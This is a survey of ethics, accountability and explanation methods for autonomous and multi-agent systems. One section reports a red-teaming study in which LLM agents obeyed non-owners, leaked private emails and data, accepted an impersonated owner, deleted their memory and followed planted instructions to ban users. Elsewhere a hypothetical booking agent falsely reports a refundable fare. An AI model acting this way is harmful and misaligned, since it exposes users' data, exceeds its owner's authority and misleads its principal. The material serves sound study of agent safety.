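# Transparency and ethics in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems

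## Agents that act for others, and the questions they raise

An autonomous agent is software or a robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. A multi-agent system consists of several agents, sometimes including people, whose actions affect one another. Research on the ethics of these systems concerns whose interests an agent should serve, how it should explain its actions, whether people can trust those explanations, and who is responsible when it does harm.

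All of these come up in an ordinary errand. Suppose a consultant in Vienna has a meeting in Lisbon at ten on Tuesday morning and tells her agent to get her there for under €600. The agent deals with an airline's sales agent and the booking agents of several hotels. It puts holds on three rooms while it compares prices, then pays for a Monday evening flight and one of the rooms, and tells her that the flight and hotel are booked and that both are refundable. On Monday morning the client postpones the meeting, and the airline refuses to refund the €380 fare.

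She asked for a trip within a budget and got one, but was it what she wanted? A flexible ticket at €450 would also have fitted the budget, and she would have chosen it if asked. Why did the agent take the cheaper fare? Its message was also false on the point that mattered, and somebody is now €380 short. The airline's agent may have given a false answer, or her own agent may never have checked the fare conditions.

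The consultant is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The developer built the agent or the model inside it, and the deployer put it to use in a product. One company may be both. Travellers who found those hotels full while the agent held three rooms are third parties, people affected by the agent who don't use, build or sell it.

In *Intelligent agents*, one of the founding surveys of the field, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) described a similar errand as a scene from the future. A digital assistant learns that a conference has accepted its user's paper, looks into travel without prompting, and presents the cheapest and most convenient options. The scene ends before anyone pays, but present-day agents also make payments. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in its first month and a half, according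 to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. The fee would give Meta, as the deployer, an interest in the purchase that the shopper may not share.

It is harder to say how many people use agents in general. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a fraud-prevention company. In that survey, 68% used an agent at least weekly for a personal task, but 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, even for a purchase they had requested. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) describes a survey of 7,675 people in which only 8% currently used "agentic AI". The two surveys almost certainly used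 different definitions of an agent.

### What makes a program an agent

Researchers have never agreed on a definition either. In the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge broadly defines an agent as a computer system, situated in some environment, that can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. Even a thermostat fits this definition, as a very simple agent. People usually mean something closer to the four properties that Wooldridge and Jennings listed. Such an agent operates without direct intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state (autonomy). It interacts with other agents and people (social ability), responds in time to changes around it (reactivity), and takes the initiative in pursuing its goals (pro-activeness).

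They also recorded two assumptions that some researchers made about agents. Veracity is the assumption that an agent will not knowingly communicate false information. Benevolence is the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals, so each always tries to do what others ask of it. These assumptions are convenient for a designer who controls every agent in the system, but they are not safe in the Lisbon case, where the airline wants its agent to sell seats and the consultant wants hers to save money. More generally, Wooldridge pointed out that other parties have their own agendas, so an agent may have to negotiate with them, reason about their goals, and do things it would not otherwise choose to do, such as paying them. The outcome then depends on several designers' choices, and possibly none of them foresaw it.

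### How three kinds of agent arrive at an action

A BDI agent is one whose programmer has given it explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people reason about what to do, but in the program the three words name data structures. Beliefs are stored information about the world. Desires are the options open to the agent, and intentions are the ones it has committed to. In Wooldridge's version the agent runs through a short cycle each time it receives new information *p*:

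1. *B* ← brf(*B*, *p*): a belief revision function updates the beliefs.
2. *D* ← options(*B*, *I*): the program generates options from its beliefs and its current intentions.
3. *I* ← filter(*B*, *D*, *I*): it drops intentions that have become unachievable or too costly, keeps the rest, and adopts new ones.
4. execute(*I*): it carries out an intention that corresponds to a direct action.

In the Lisbon case, the agent might first commit to arriving by Monday night. On the next pass, it generates more specific options for carrying out that intention, say three flights. It commits to one of them and continues until it reaches an action it can perform directly, such as paying €380 to a particular airline. The filter must satisfy filter(*B*, *D*, *I*) ⊆ *I* ∪ *D*, so every intention is either one the agent already had or one of the options it has just generated. A programmer who saves the agent's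 successive states can therefore trace a payment back to the goal behind it.

That does not make the agent's choices good ones. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared "bold" BDI agents, which never reconsider their intentions, with "cautious" ones, which do so constantly. Bold agents did better where the environment changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. Where it changed fast, the cautious agents tended to do better. A bold travel agent could buy the ticket an hour after the client had written to postpone, and the loss would result from a setting that a programmer chose. BDI programs have still done serious work. Rao and Georgeff (1995) described one for managing air traffic, which was then being tested at Sydney airport.

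A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. It acts, often in a simulation, and receives a numerical reward after each action. Its policy, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later ones count for less. Many such agents learn an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow an action, and take the action with the highest estimate.

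Suppose a travel-booking agent's reward is a fixed bonus for arriving on time, minus the ticket price in euros. The agent would learn to score a €380 ticket 70 points above a €450 one if both arrive on time. If the designer left refunds out of the reward, training could not teach the agent to value a ticket's flexibility. The finished agent contains the scores but no explanation of why they differ. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, class such "model-free" agents as reactive because they have no model of the world and choose one action at a time. Other reinforcement-learning agents learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it.

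In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions. The model is a neural network that generates text one piece at a time, drawing each piece from probabilities it computes from all the preceding text. Ordinary software assembles the model's input from the deployer's instructions, the consultant's request, descriptions of the available tools, and a transcript of events so far. The model then writes either a message to the user or a structured request to use a tool, for example to search for flights to Lisbon on Monday. The software runs the search, adds the results to the input and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a closing message, such as the one in which the agent told the consultant that her ticket was refundable.

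In such an agent, her goal is a sentence in the input, but how that sentence leads to one fare and not another depends on billions of numerical parameters that nobody wrote by hand. Messages from the airline's agent arrive in the same stream of text as her instructions and can also influence the next action. The categories overlap, since developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train language models to use tools.

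### Transparency, responsibility, accountability and liability

Transparency is the availability of accurate information about what an agent is, what it did and how it decides. An explanation is narrower and gives the reason the agent acted as it did. The consultant's question is contrastive because she wants to know why the agent bought the €380 fare instead of the €450 one. The €450 fare, the alternative she has in mind, is called the foil. If the deployer sends her the full log, the surrounding software's record of every search, message and payment, she has a good deal of transparency but may still have no explanation. She could read hundreds of entries and confirm that the agent bought the cheap fare without learning why. The agent's message about refundable bookings is a self-report, meaning its own statement of what it did. Here a log could show that the self-report is false.

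*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) gives the usual distinction between forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to bring something about, and backward-looking responsibility, which links an agent to an outcome that has already happened. In *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (2021), Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues define the forward-looking kind by ability alone, without duty, and use two driverless cars at a junction to show that the two kinds can fall on different parties. Before the cars cross, neither can guarantee a safe passage alone, because neither controls the other. Together they can guarantee it by going one after the other, so the pair is responsible for crossing safely. If they crash, each car is individually responsible, because each could have prevented the crash by stopping. Blame also requires knowledge, so a car that could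 not judge the other's speed may be responsible for the crash without being blameworthy.

The lost fare has the same structure. The consultant's agent had a forward-looking responsibility to check the conditions, as part of its job. Looking back, that agent could have prevented the loss, but so could the airline's agent, by stating the conditions, or the consultant, by asking for a flexible ticket. Failure attribution is researchers' term for identifying which agent and which step caused a team of agents to fail at a task.

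Accountability is a relation between two parties in which one must explain its conduct to the other, who can judge that conduct and demand a remedy. A person can be responsible for something without being accountable to anyone for it. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, borrow an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick. A bus passenger leaves a seat empty, and the strangers on either side of it meet and later marry. The passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody will ever ask the passenger to justify it.

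Cranefield and Oren report a review by Jonathan Fox of the evidence from human institutions, which found that neither transparency nor accountability necessarily produces the other. An institution can be transparent just by publishing information it already holds. It is accountable in a soft sense if others can demand answers from it, and fully accountable only if they can also impose sanctions or obtain compensation. A consultant with a complete log is still not accountable if nobody reads the complaints it receives.

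Liability is a legal duty to bear the consequences of harm, for example by paying damages. It does not always coincide with blame. A deployer might owe her €380 although none of its staff did anything wrong, and a careless engineer might owe nothing, depending on the law of contract, agency and products. Some philosophers worry about a responsibility gap, in which an agent does harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. A legal rule could still make someone pay, but it would not by itself close that gap.

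Writers on the subject use these words differently. Cranefield and Oren cite a review that counted 113 distinct conceptions of accountability in 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations. Yazdanpanah and colleagues call an agent accountable if it had a task and was able to fulfil it but did not, whether or not anyone has the power to question the agent.

### Dignum's three principles and the research community

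The computer scientist Virginia Dignum, then at Delft University of Technology, made an early and influential attempt to turn these ideas into a programme. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2017) noted that people often characterise AI systems by their autonomy, interactivity and adaptability, and proposed adding accountability, responsibility and transparency (ART). Accountability requires a system to explain and justify its decisions to users and others it deals with. Dignum wanted those decisions to be derivable from the algorithms that made them, and the agent to represent the moral values and social norms that bear on them. Responsibility covers the role of people and a system's capability to answer for its decisions and identify errors. Transparency is the need to "describe, inspect and reproduce" the mechanisms by which a system decides and learns, and to govern its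 data properly.

Dignum's notion of accountability is therefore closer to explanation than to the relation between the consultant and whoever must answer to her. It gives nobody the power to judge the answer or demand a remedy, and Dignum left liability to governments and citizens. The demand for derivable decisions also suits a BDI agent far better than a neural network, and she observed that the deep-learning methods of the time could not meaningfully link decisions to inputs. ART set an agenda more than it supplied methods, and she wrote that concrete approaches to responsible design were "mostly non-existent". *Ethics of AI* (2021), a systematic literature review, called the framework widely adopted, but found that few of the studies it covered treated responsibility as a separate principle, possibly because writers treated it as part of accountability.

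Dignum's proposal reached a research community that had long worked on agents. Its main meeting, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), was formed by merging three earlier ones and was first held in Bologna in 2002. Since 2019 the EXTRAAMAS workshops have focused on explanation in agents and multi-agent systems; Dignum sits on their advisory board. The call for the 2026 edition, the *8th International Workshop on EXplainable, Trustworthy, and Responsible AI and Multi-Agent Systems*, still lists planning, negotiation and reasoning about norms. It also invites work on whether explanations from tool-using language-model agents are reliable and faithful, and on the liability and auditability of AI systems.

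AAMAS added an area for generative and agentic AI in 2026. According to IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026), the new area drew 191 submissions, more than any other area except machine learning and game theory. The area for coordination, organisations, institutions, norms and ethics drew 53, although authors writing on the ethics of language-model agents could have chosen either area.

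## Whose interests an agent should serve, and how ethical limits are built in

A consultant's agent held rooms at three Lisbon hotels while it compared prices. This served her well and cost her nothing, but it also kept two rooms she would never use off the market, so another traveller may have paid more for a worse one. She can reasonably expect her agent to be loyal to her, but its actions also affect people who never agreed to them.

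One view is that the agent is an obedient tool and owes nobody anything. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, call robots tools, "albeit very special tools", and hold that responsibility for their behaviour must always lie with people. This view keeps people answerable, but it gives the agent little guidance in situations its instructions don't cover. The consultant said nothing about refunds, so the agent could not decide which fare to buy by obedience alone.

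The law holds fiduciaries, such as lawyers and trustees, to a higher standard. They must put someone else's interests first when they use their discretion. A fiduciary agent would have asked her about refunds. It would also have to disregard any fee its deployer earns from the sale, like the one Meta plans to charge. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) cite the legal scholar Noam Kolt's argument that software agents lack the loyalty mechanisms that traditionally constrain human agents.

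Others think an agent should respect duties to everyone it affects. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a position paper by philosophers and engineers, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) ask how to build systems that uphold the values of the society around them. An agent does not have to be a moral being to do this. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) discuss programs that weigh right and wrong explicitly but do not choose their own criteria for either. They argue that the developer or deployer is then responsible for making sure the reasoning is ethical. In practice, a duty to other travellers would be a design requirement, such as holding only one room at a time.

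An agent can be loyal to its user and still have wider duties, as a lawyer works for a client but may not forge evidence. Loyalty within limits is probably the most defensible position, but it doesn't settle what the limits are or who sets them. Legal limits alone would not help the other travellers much if holding three rooms is legal.

### Agents that obeyed people who did not own them

An agent can be loyal only if it can tell who its principal is. Shapira and colleagues tested this with six language-model agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord, and could run commands without restriction. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

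People who did not own the agents often got what they wanted just by asking. Two agents, Mira and Doug, ran commands and transferred files for a researcher who was not their owner and gave no good reason. Another researcher told an agent named Ash that time was running out, and Ash sent a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine, none of which concerned the researcher. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number, bank details and medical information. Ash also reset its owner's email setup because a non-owner wanted a secret deleted.

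A researcher also impersonated Ash's owner, Chris, by changing their display name to Chris's. Ash checked the permanent user ID in the existing channel and refused to cooperate, but in a new private channel it accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and handed over administrative access.

In one case the outsider had a real grievance, but the agent, Ash, could not judge how much it owed them. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them objected. Ash offered to remove the name, which would probably have been enough. The researcher rejected each remedy as too small until Ash had deleted parts of its memory and agreed to leave the server. Ash stayed only because Chris told it to.

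The model's provider also had influence. An agent called Quinn, which ran on Kimi, repeatedly broke off when its user asked about politically sensitive subjects, including the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, and showed the user only an "unknown error". Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese company that hosts the model.

The agents also refused many requests, mostly judging them by whether they looked harmful rather than by who was asking. They would not forge an email's sender address or alter a bank account number in stored messages, and one resisted more than 14 variations of a trick using fake administrator tags. Doug warned Mira that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to both of them, and Mira agreed to stop complying.

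Shapira and colleagues infer that current agents lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom they serve, whom else they affect and what they owe to each. By default, agents satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or coercive. The researchers attribute this partly to the fact that instructions and data arrive in a single stream of text, so a model can't reliably authenticate an order. This also complicates proposals that agents should follow the law, because whether an action is lawful can depend on who asked for it.

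The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. The argument about text applies more to the model than to the software around it. User IDs were available from Discord, so a few lines of code could have blocked requests to delete files from anyone except Chris. Code helps less when a stranger sends an email that the agent should answer politely without revealing the contents of the mailbox.

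### What a weaker agent costs its principal

An agent may serve its user badly even when it is clear who that user is. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real products, from electronic devices to houses, with each model playing both buyer and seller. The seller's agent had an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget.

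The choice of model mattered more for the seller than for the buyer. When GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator, was the seller, the gap in average discount between the best and worst buyers was only 2.6%, but when it was the buyer, the gap between sellers reached 14.9%. As sellers, most models also earned roughly 9.6 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. Because GPT-3.5 was already an old model, these results probably exaggerate the gap between products that people would choose from. But Zhu and colleagues also found that larger models within the Qwen2.5 family got better deals in both roles.

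Some buyer agents exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price, and some sellers accepted less than the wholesale cost. Buyer agents with high budgets also settled more readily, despite instructions to get the lowest price they could. The consultant might have done better to tell her agent that she had €450.

Anthropic tried something similar with real goods. For a week in December 2025, its Claude agents bought and sold on behalf of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for items from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls, as Anthropic's *Project Deal* recounts. Without telling the participants, Anthropic also ran a parallel experiment that varied whether the larger Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 represented them.

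VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports Anthropic's finding that people with the larger model, Opus, did better. Sellers earned $2.68 more per item and buyers paid $2.45 less, each more than a tenth of the average price of about $22. The gain was nearly the same for buyers and sellers, which suggests that the sellers' advantage in Zhu's experiment may depend on the set-up.

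The participants with weaker agents did not notice that they were losing out. This weakens the case that competition will produce good agents, since customers can't leave a bad agent if they don't know they have one. More loyal agents would not remove the inequality either. When two agents negotiate a price, any gain for one principal is a loss for the other, and a loyal agent might even hide that it is software if that helped its principal.

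### A component that picks the least bad option

A budget is the easiest limit to build in. Ordinary code can block any payment above €600, whatever the language model outputs. Other limits are harder because every available action may break some rule, and the program then needs a way to compare how serious the violations are.

A common design puts a separate component between planning and acting to check candidate actions against rules and decide which may go ahead. According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Ronald Arkin introduced this idea to autonomous systems as an "ethical governor". A governor that can only forbid plans leaves the system with none to carry out if every plan is bad. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues therefore built a BDI agent that picks the most ethical plan available, even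 if that plan breaks a rule.

An example comes from a forerunner of that work by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. An unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. In a version cut down to three rules, the policy ranks them by how bad it is to break each one:

- Rank 1: do not damage your own aircraft.
- Rank 2: do not collide with airport hardware.
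- Rank 3: do not collide with people.

A route planner proposes two ways off the runway and labels each with the rules it might break. The left route leads towards runway lights, and the right route leads towards a member of staff who has strayed onto the airfield.

| Route | Ranks of the rules at risk | Gravest |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Turn right | 1, 3 | 3 |

The component compares the gravest violations first. Since 2 is lower than 3, the aircraft turns left. The original case has a fourth rule, against hitting a manned aircraft, and a third route that might break it, but the aircraft still turns left.

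If the gravest violations tie, the component compares the next gravest, and so on until it finds a difference. In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel. Landing on an empty public road would break rules of ranks 4 and 2, and landing in a field with power lines would break rules of ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both options break a rank 4 rule, but only the field landing breaks a rank 3 rule, so the aircraft lands on the road. Violations never add up across ranks, so no amount of broken lighting outweighs a risk to one person.

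The method records only whether a plan risks breaking a rule, so a remote chance of hitting the staff member counts as much as a near certainty. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the component takes over only in exceptional circumstances, on the assumption that earlier testing or verification has made normal operation ethical.

A component of this kind can also monitor conversation. Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues (2021), in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, built one for customer-service chat. In their example, a customer asks about a product's features and the sales agent replies that it is environmentally friendly. The component translates the reply into a logical statement and finds the phrase among its "sensitive slogans". Because it has no information that the phrase is relevant to the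 question, it classes the answer as unethical and alerts the sales agent. The prototype therefore implements a duty to a third party by protecting the customer from the company's own agent. But the translator handles only simple sentences, and they had tried the prototype on very few examples. Translation would also be the weak point in monitoring a language-model agent, which can write almost anything.

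### What model checking proves

When the rules are explicit, researchers can check the component far more thoroughly than by trying a few cases. Model checking is an automatic method that explores every possible run of a model of the program and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. Dennis and colleagues applied it to a scenario in which another aircraft flies straight at the unmanned one and may keep matching its attempts to get out of the way. One property was:

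□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate({φ₃, φ₄}))

Here □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes". The rule φ₃ forbids hitting objects on the ground, and φ₄, the most serious rule, forbids hitting another aircraft. The formula means that whenever the agent selects a plan that breaks φ₃, it believes that every untried plan breaks φ₃ or φ₄. The checker proved four such properties, one for each rule, taking 21 to 25 seconds and exploring 54 program states for each. Together they show that the agent selects a plan that breaks a rule only if it believes that every untried plan breaks one at least as serious.

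The 2016 paper guarantees only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the runway sensors miss the member of staff, the planner labels the right turn with rank 1 alone, while the left turn still has ranks 1 and 2. The component then prefers to turn right, into the person, and the proof still holds. The component also does not check the planner's labels. In the prototype, the programmers wrote both the plans and the labels by hand.

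The proof also doesn't show that the rules are right. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that would not evacuate people during a fire. They had programmed it with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology under which a bad consequence may not be the means to a good one. It was dark, so people could leave only if the house turned on the lights. The programmers had given turning on the lights a value of −1, because it used electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. The total was positive, but the principle ruled out the evacuation because the lights were both a bad consequence and the means of escape.

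The developers could not at first agree on how to fix this problem. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue against relying on approval from stakeholders, the people whose values the system should reflect, because each number and causal link looked reasonable and many people would have approved them. Dennis and Fisher recommend checking the rules themselves against scenarios with a known right answer, such as that the house should always evacuate in a fire. Engineers call this validation, which checks whether they have built the correct system, as distinct from verification, which checks whether they have built the system correctly.

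More recent work covers more complicated settings. *Formal Raising* (2026) cites a method by Ghosh and Smith that classes a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and checks the drone's behaviour as its surroundings change. But Charisi and colleagues thought it unrealistic to verify a complex system completely, partly because it is hard to prove how learned components will behave. Developers of a language-model agent might be able to verify the component that blocks a payment, but not the model that proposed the payment.

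### Disagreement and misuse

Ethical theories disagree, so critics can fairly ask which decisions an ethical component should treat as right. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one, and people don't generally agree on what to do. One reply is to treat the theory as an input, as Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein do in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*. They design agents that complete their task as well as possible while following a given ethical framework. Dennis and Fisher add that many situations, like the fire, do have an agreed answer.

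Another reply is to let the machine learn ethics from examples, so that nobody has to pick a theory. Charisi and colleagues doubt that this works, because someone still has to decide which features of a case the machine uses, and choosing consequences over motives largely determines the theory.

People are left to settle this disagreement, and Charisi and colleagues name designers, users and regulators as the groups with a stake in the answer. They suggest that the user of a care robot might set its privacy preferences, which seems sensible when the privacy is the user's own. This would not work for the hotel rooms. The consultant has little reason to rank other travellers' convenience above hers, and they have no access to her agent's settings, so rules that protect third parties like them have to come from someone other than the principal.

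A further objection is that a machine able to work out the ethical action can also work out the opposite. Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated this with two small humanoid robots and two buttons, one of which won a reward. One robot stood in for a person who did not know which button to choose. The other, its assistant, knew the answer and had an ethical layer that predicted the results of five possible actions and gave each a score, *q*. The programmers changed one line:

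- *q* = *q*(human): the assistant waved the "person" away from the wrong button.
- *q* = *q*(robot): it went to the winning button itself.
- *q* = −*q*(human): it pointed the "person" to the losing button.

This result is hard to avoid because any program that can rank outcomes from best to worst for somebody can be made to choose the worst. Leaving out the ethics would not remove the danger, because developers have other reasons to build software that predicts what people want, such as winning negotiations. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots authenticate their rules with a secure server, but expected determined designers and hackers to get round it. They concluded that preventing misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and requires governance backed by legislation. An aircraft program with its ranking reversed would fail the original model-checking test, so model checking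 could help a regulator, but only if the regulator can examine the version in use.

An attacker may not need to change a language-model agent's code to make it cause harm. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special instructions. On one of them, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because their names were on a list of banned members that the researcher had added. Unlike the aircraft agent, which could choose its actions but not its ethical policy, Ash could rewrite even its own operating instructions, so its rules held only as long as it resisted persuasion. It is not obvious who is to blame when an agent fails to resist.

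## How an agent works out an explanation of its action

The consultant wants to know why her agent bought the €380 fare instead of the €450 one. If a programmer gave the agent explicit goals and plans, software can search them for the answer. If the agent learned its behaviour, it has no written goals to search, so somebody has to infer its reasons from what it did.

Either approach can produce an explanation that sounds right but is wrong. Sado and colleagues note that post-hoc explanations, which software constructs after the event, may not match the reasoning behind the decision. Language-model agents can also write their own explanations, but the accuracy of these is similarly doubtful. An explanation that misses the real cause is of little use to the consultant, because fixing what it mentions would not stop the agent from buying the wrong ticket again.

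### Reading reasons from a goal-plan tree

A BDI agent is the easiest kind to explain because its program already contains beliefs, goals and plans, and people use much the same ideas to explain their own choices. In 2021, Michael Winikoff, Galina Sidorenko, Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum published a method for answering "why did you do X?" in these terms. Winikoff extended it to "why did you do X instead of F?" in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026).

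The method works on a goal-plan tree, which sets out all the ways an agent's program can pursue a goal. The tips of the tree are actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can do it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Every other node is a goal with branches below it, and a branch may have a condition that must hold before the agent can use it. There are five types of goal:

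- *all*: the agent does everything below the goal, in any order.
- *seq*: the agent does everything below the goal, in a fixed order.
- *one*: the agent picks one branch whose condition holds.
- *sone*: the agent goes through the branches in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition holds.
- *xone*: the agent takes one branch, and the conditions never allow more than one.

In Winikoff's example, an agent has three ways to achieve its goal of getting coffee. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and the agent needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's, before it goes to the kitchen. Office coffee is free and decent, but it comes from the office of a colleague, Ann, who has to be in. Shop coffee is good but costs money. The choice between the three is a *one* goal, and so is the choice between the two cards. Each way of getting coffee is a *seq* goal, with steps such as going to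 the shop, paying and collecting the coffee.

Suppose that Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee there. Somebody then asks, "Why did you get your own card?" To answer, the method collects three kinds of explanatory factor:

1. **Desires** are the goals above the action in the tree. The method skips goals that only offer a choice, because "I want kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I want coffee".
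2. **Beliefs** are the conditions that made the action possible, including the preconditions of earlier actions, and the failed conditions that ruled out other branches. The method omits anything the agent's own earlier steps brought about. An explanation of collecting coffee at the shop would not mention being at the shop, since the agent had just gone there.
3. **Valuings** are preferences. If another branch of a *one* goal was available and the agent did not take it, the method records that the agent valued it less than the branch it took.

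The method treats failed conditions differently for each type of goal. For a *one* goal, it lists every unavailable branch. For a *sone* goal, it lists only the branches that came before the chosen branch. For an *xone* goal, it lists none, since the chosen branch's condition already excludes the others.

For the question about the card, the method finds six factors: one desire, three beliefs and two valuings.

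### What the foil filters out

Six reasons are a lot to give for choosing one card. Winikoff proposes using a contrastive question to filter them. Someone who asks "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" isn't questioning the decision to have kitchen coffee, because both cards lead to it.

The method therefore finds the lowest goal in the tree that lies above both the action and the foil, which here is getting a staff card. The two courses of action diverge at this goal, so the method keeps the factors from this choice or below it and drops those from higher up.

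| Factor in the full answer | With a colleague's card as the foil |
|---|---|
| Desire: to get kitchen coffee | Drops out, since both cards serve this goal |
| Belief: a staff card is available | Drops out, since it is a condition of kitchen coffee in general |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | Drops out, since it concerns the earlier choice of coffee |
| Valuing: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | Drops out for the same reason |
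| Belief: the agent's own card is available | Stays |
| Valuing: its own card over a colleague's | Stays |

The answer is now that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

The method also leaves out the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff justifies this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation: a person who asks about one action implies that it was the first thing they found odd. This is often reasonable, but people can only ask about what they notice. The consultant noticed a payment, but the mistake may have come several steps earlier.

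Many people have a foil in mind but don't state it, and just ask "why did you do that?" The method then finds every valid foil and combines the answers, keeping any factor that matters for at least one of them. A valid foil is an action that the agent did not take, where the foil and the action it did take are possible first steps of different branches below the same choice. For getting the agent's own card, there are three valid foils: getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Going to the shop brings back every reason for preferring the kitchen, so the combined answer has all six factors again and is no shorter.

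Winikoff used 1,000 random trees to test how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. Each tree had at least 20 nodes, up to five levels, and between two and five branches below each goal, figures taken from other researchers' tree for a pancake-making robot. For every action in every tree, a program compared the full explanation with the contrastive one for each valid foil. Once full explanations passed about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length however long the full one became. This makes sense because the filter removes goals and choices above the point where the action and the foil diverge, and a bigger tree adds more of these. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator and one for a logistics system.

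The test covered only stated foils, so it does not show how much shorter the answers to ordinary "why?" questions would be. It also measured length but not quality. Winikoff's study with human participants had mixed results, and one of its scenarios suggests why. The pancake robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and explained, "I did this because I have a spatula." The foil was tossing the pan. Anyone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was ready, but the filter had removed that information.

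### How close the answer is to the real cause

The desires and beliefs in these explanations are plausibly real causes of the action, because they are the goals and conditions the program used when it chose what to do. Sado and colleagues describe how BDI systems typically log the agent's past mental states, and an algorithm selects the relevant ones when an explanation is requested. If the log is accurate and the tree matches the running program, the agent got its own card partly because the condition for doing so was true.

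A false belief can still be the real cause of an agent's action. If a BDI travel agent bought the €380 ticket because it wrongly believed the fare was refundable, the explanation would help the consultant a great deal by revealing the mistake. It would not show where the belief came from unless the log also recorded that.

The valuings are less well supported, because the method infers the agent's preferences from its choices. An agent that picked at random between its available branches would appear to have preferences too. If the consultant asked about the two fares, the answer might be only that her agent valued the cheap one more, which she could already infer from the receipt. Programmers can make the explanation more informative by recording how each option affects things the agent is meant to value, such as cost or quality, as the 2021 method did. The explanation could then include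 the €70 saving, but that would be the real reason only if the agent used the same information to choose.

The tree limits both the questions the method can handle and the answers it can give. For example, the consultant may want to know why the agent didn't ask her first. If no branch of the tree involves asking her, then asking is not a valid foil, and the method can't answer her question. The agent didn't ask because its programmer didn't write that branch.

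### Deciding when to explain

An agent that explained every step would soon annoy its user. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) proposes that a robot should explain only what is likely to surprise its user. In the paper's example of a surprising action, a robot that has to move cups from a table to the dishwasher goes to the dishwasher first, even though it is standing near the table.

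For each action *a*, the robot keeps a set *N*(*a*) of the actions that its user would expect to come next. When it adopts a plan, it goes through the actions in order:

1. It takes an action *aᵢ* and the one that follows, *aᵢ*₊₁.
2. If *aᵢ*₊₁ is not in *N*(*aᵢ*), it marks *aᵢ*₊₁ for explanation.
3. It then adds *aᵢ*₊₁ to *N*(*aᵢ*), so that it won't explain the same step again.

If the sets start empty, the robot explains each pair of actions the first time it occurs. A programmer can avoid this by adding obvious pairs beforehand, such as opening a door and going through it. The robot can also keep separate sets for different people, since the person who ordered the cleaning knows more about it than someone who has just walked in.

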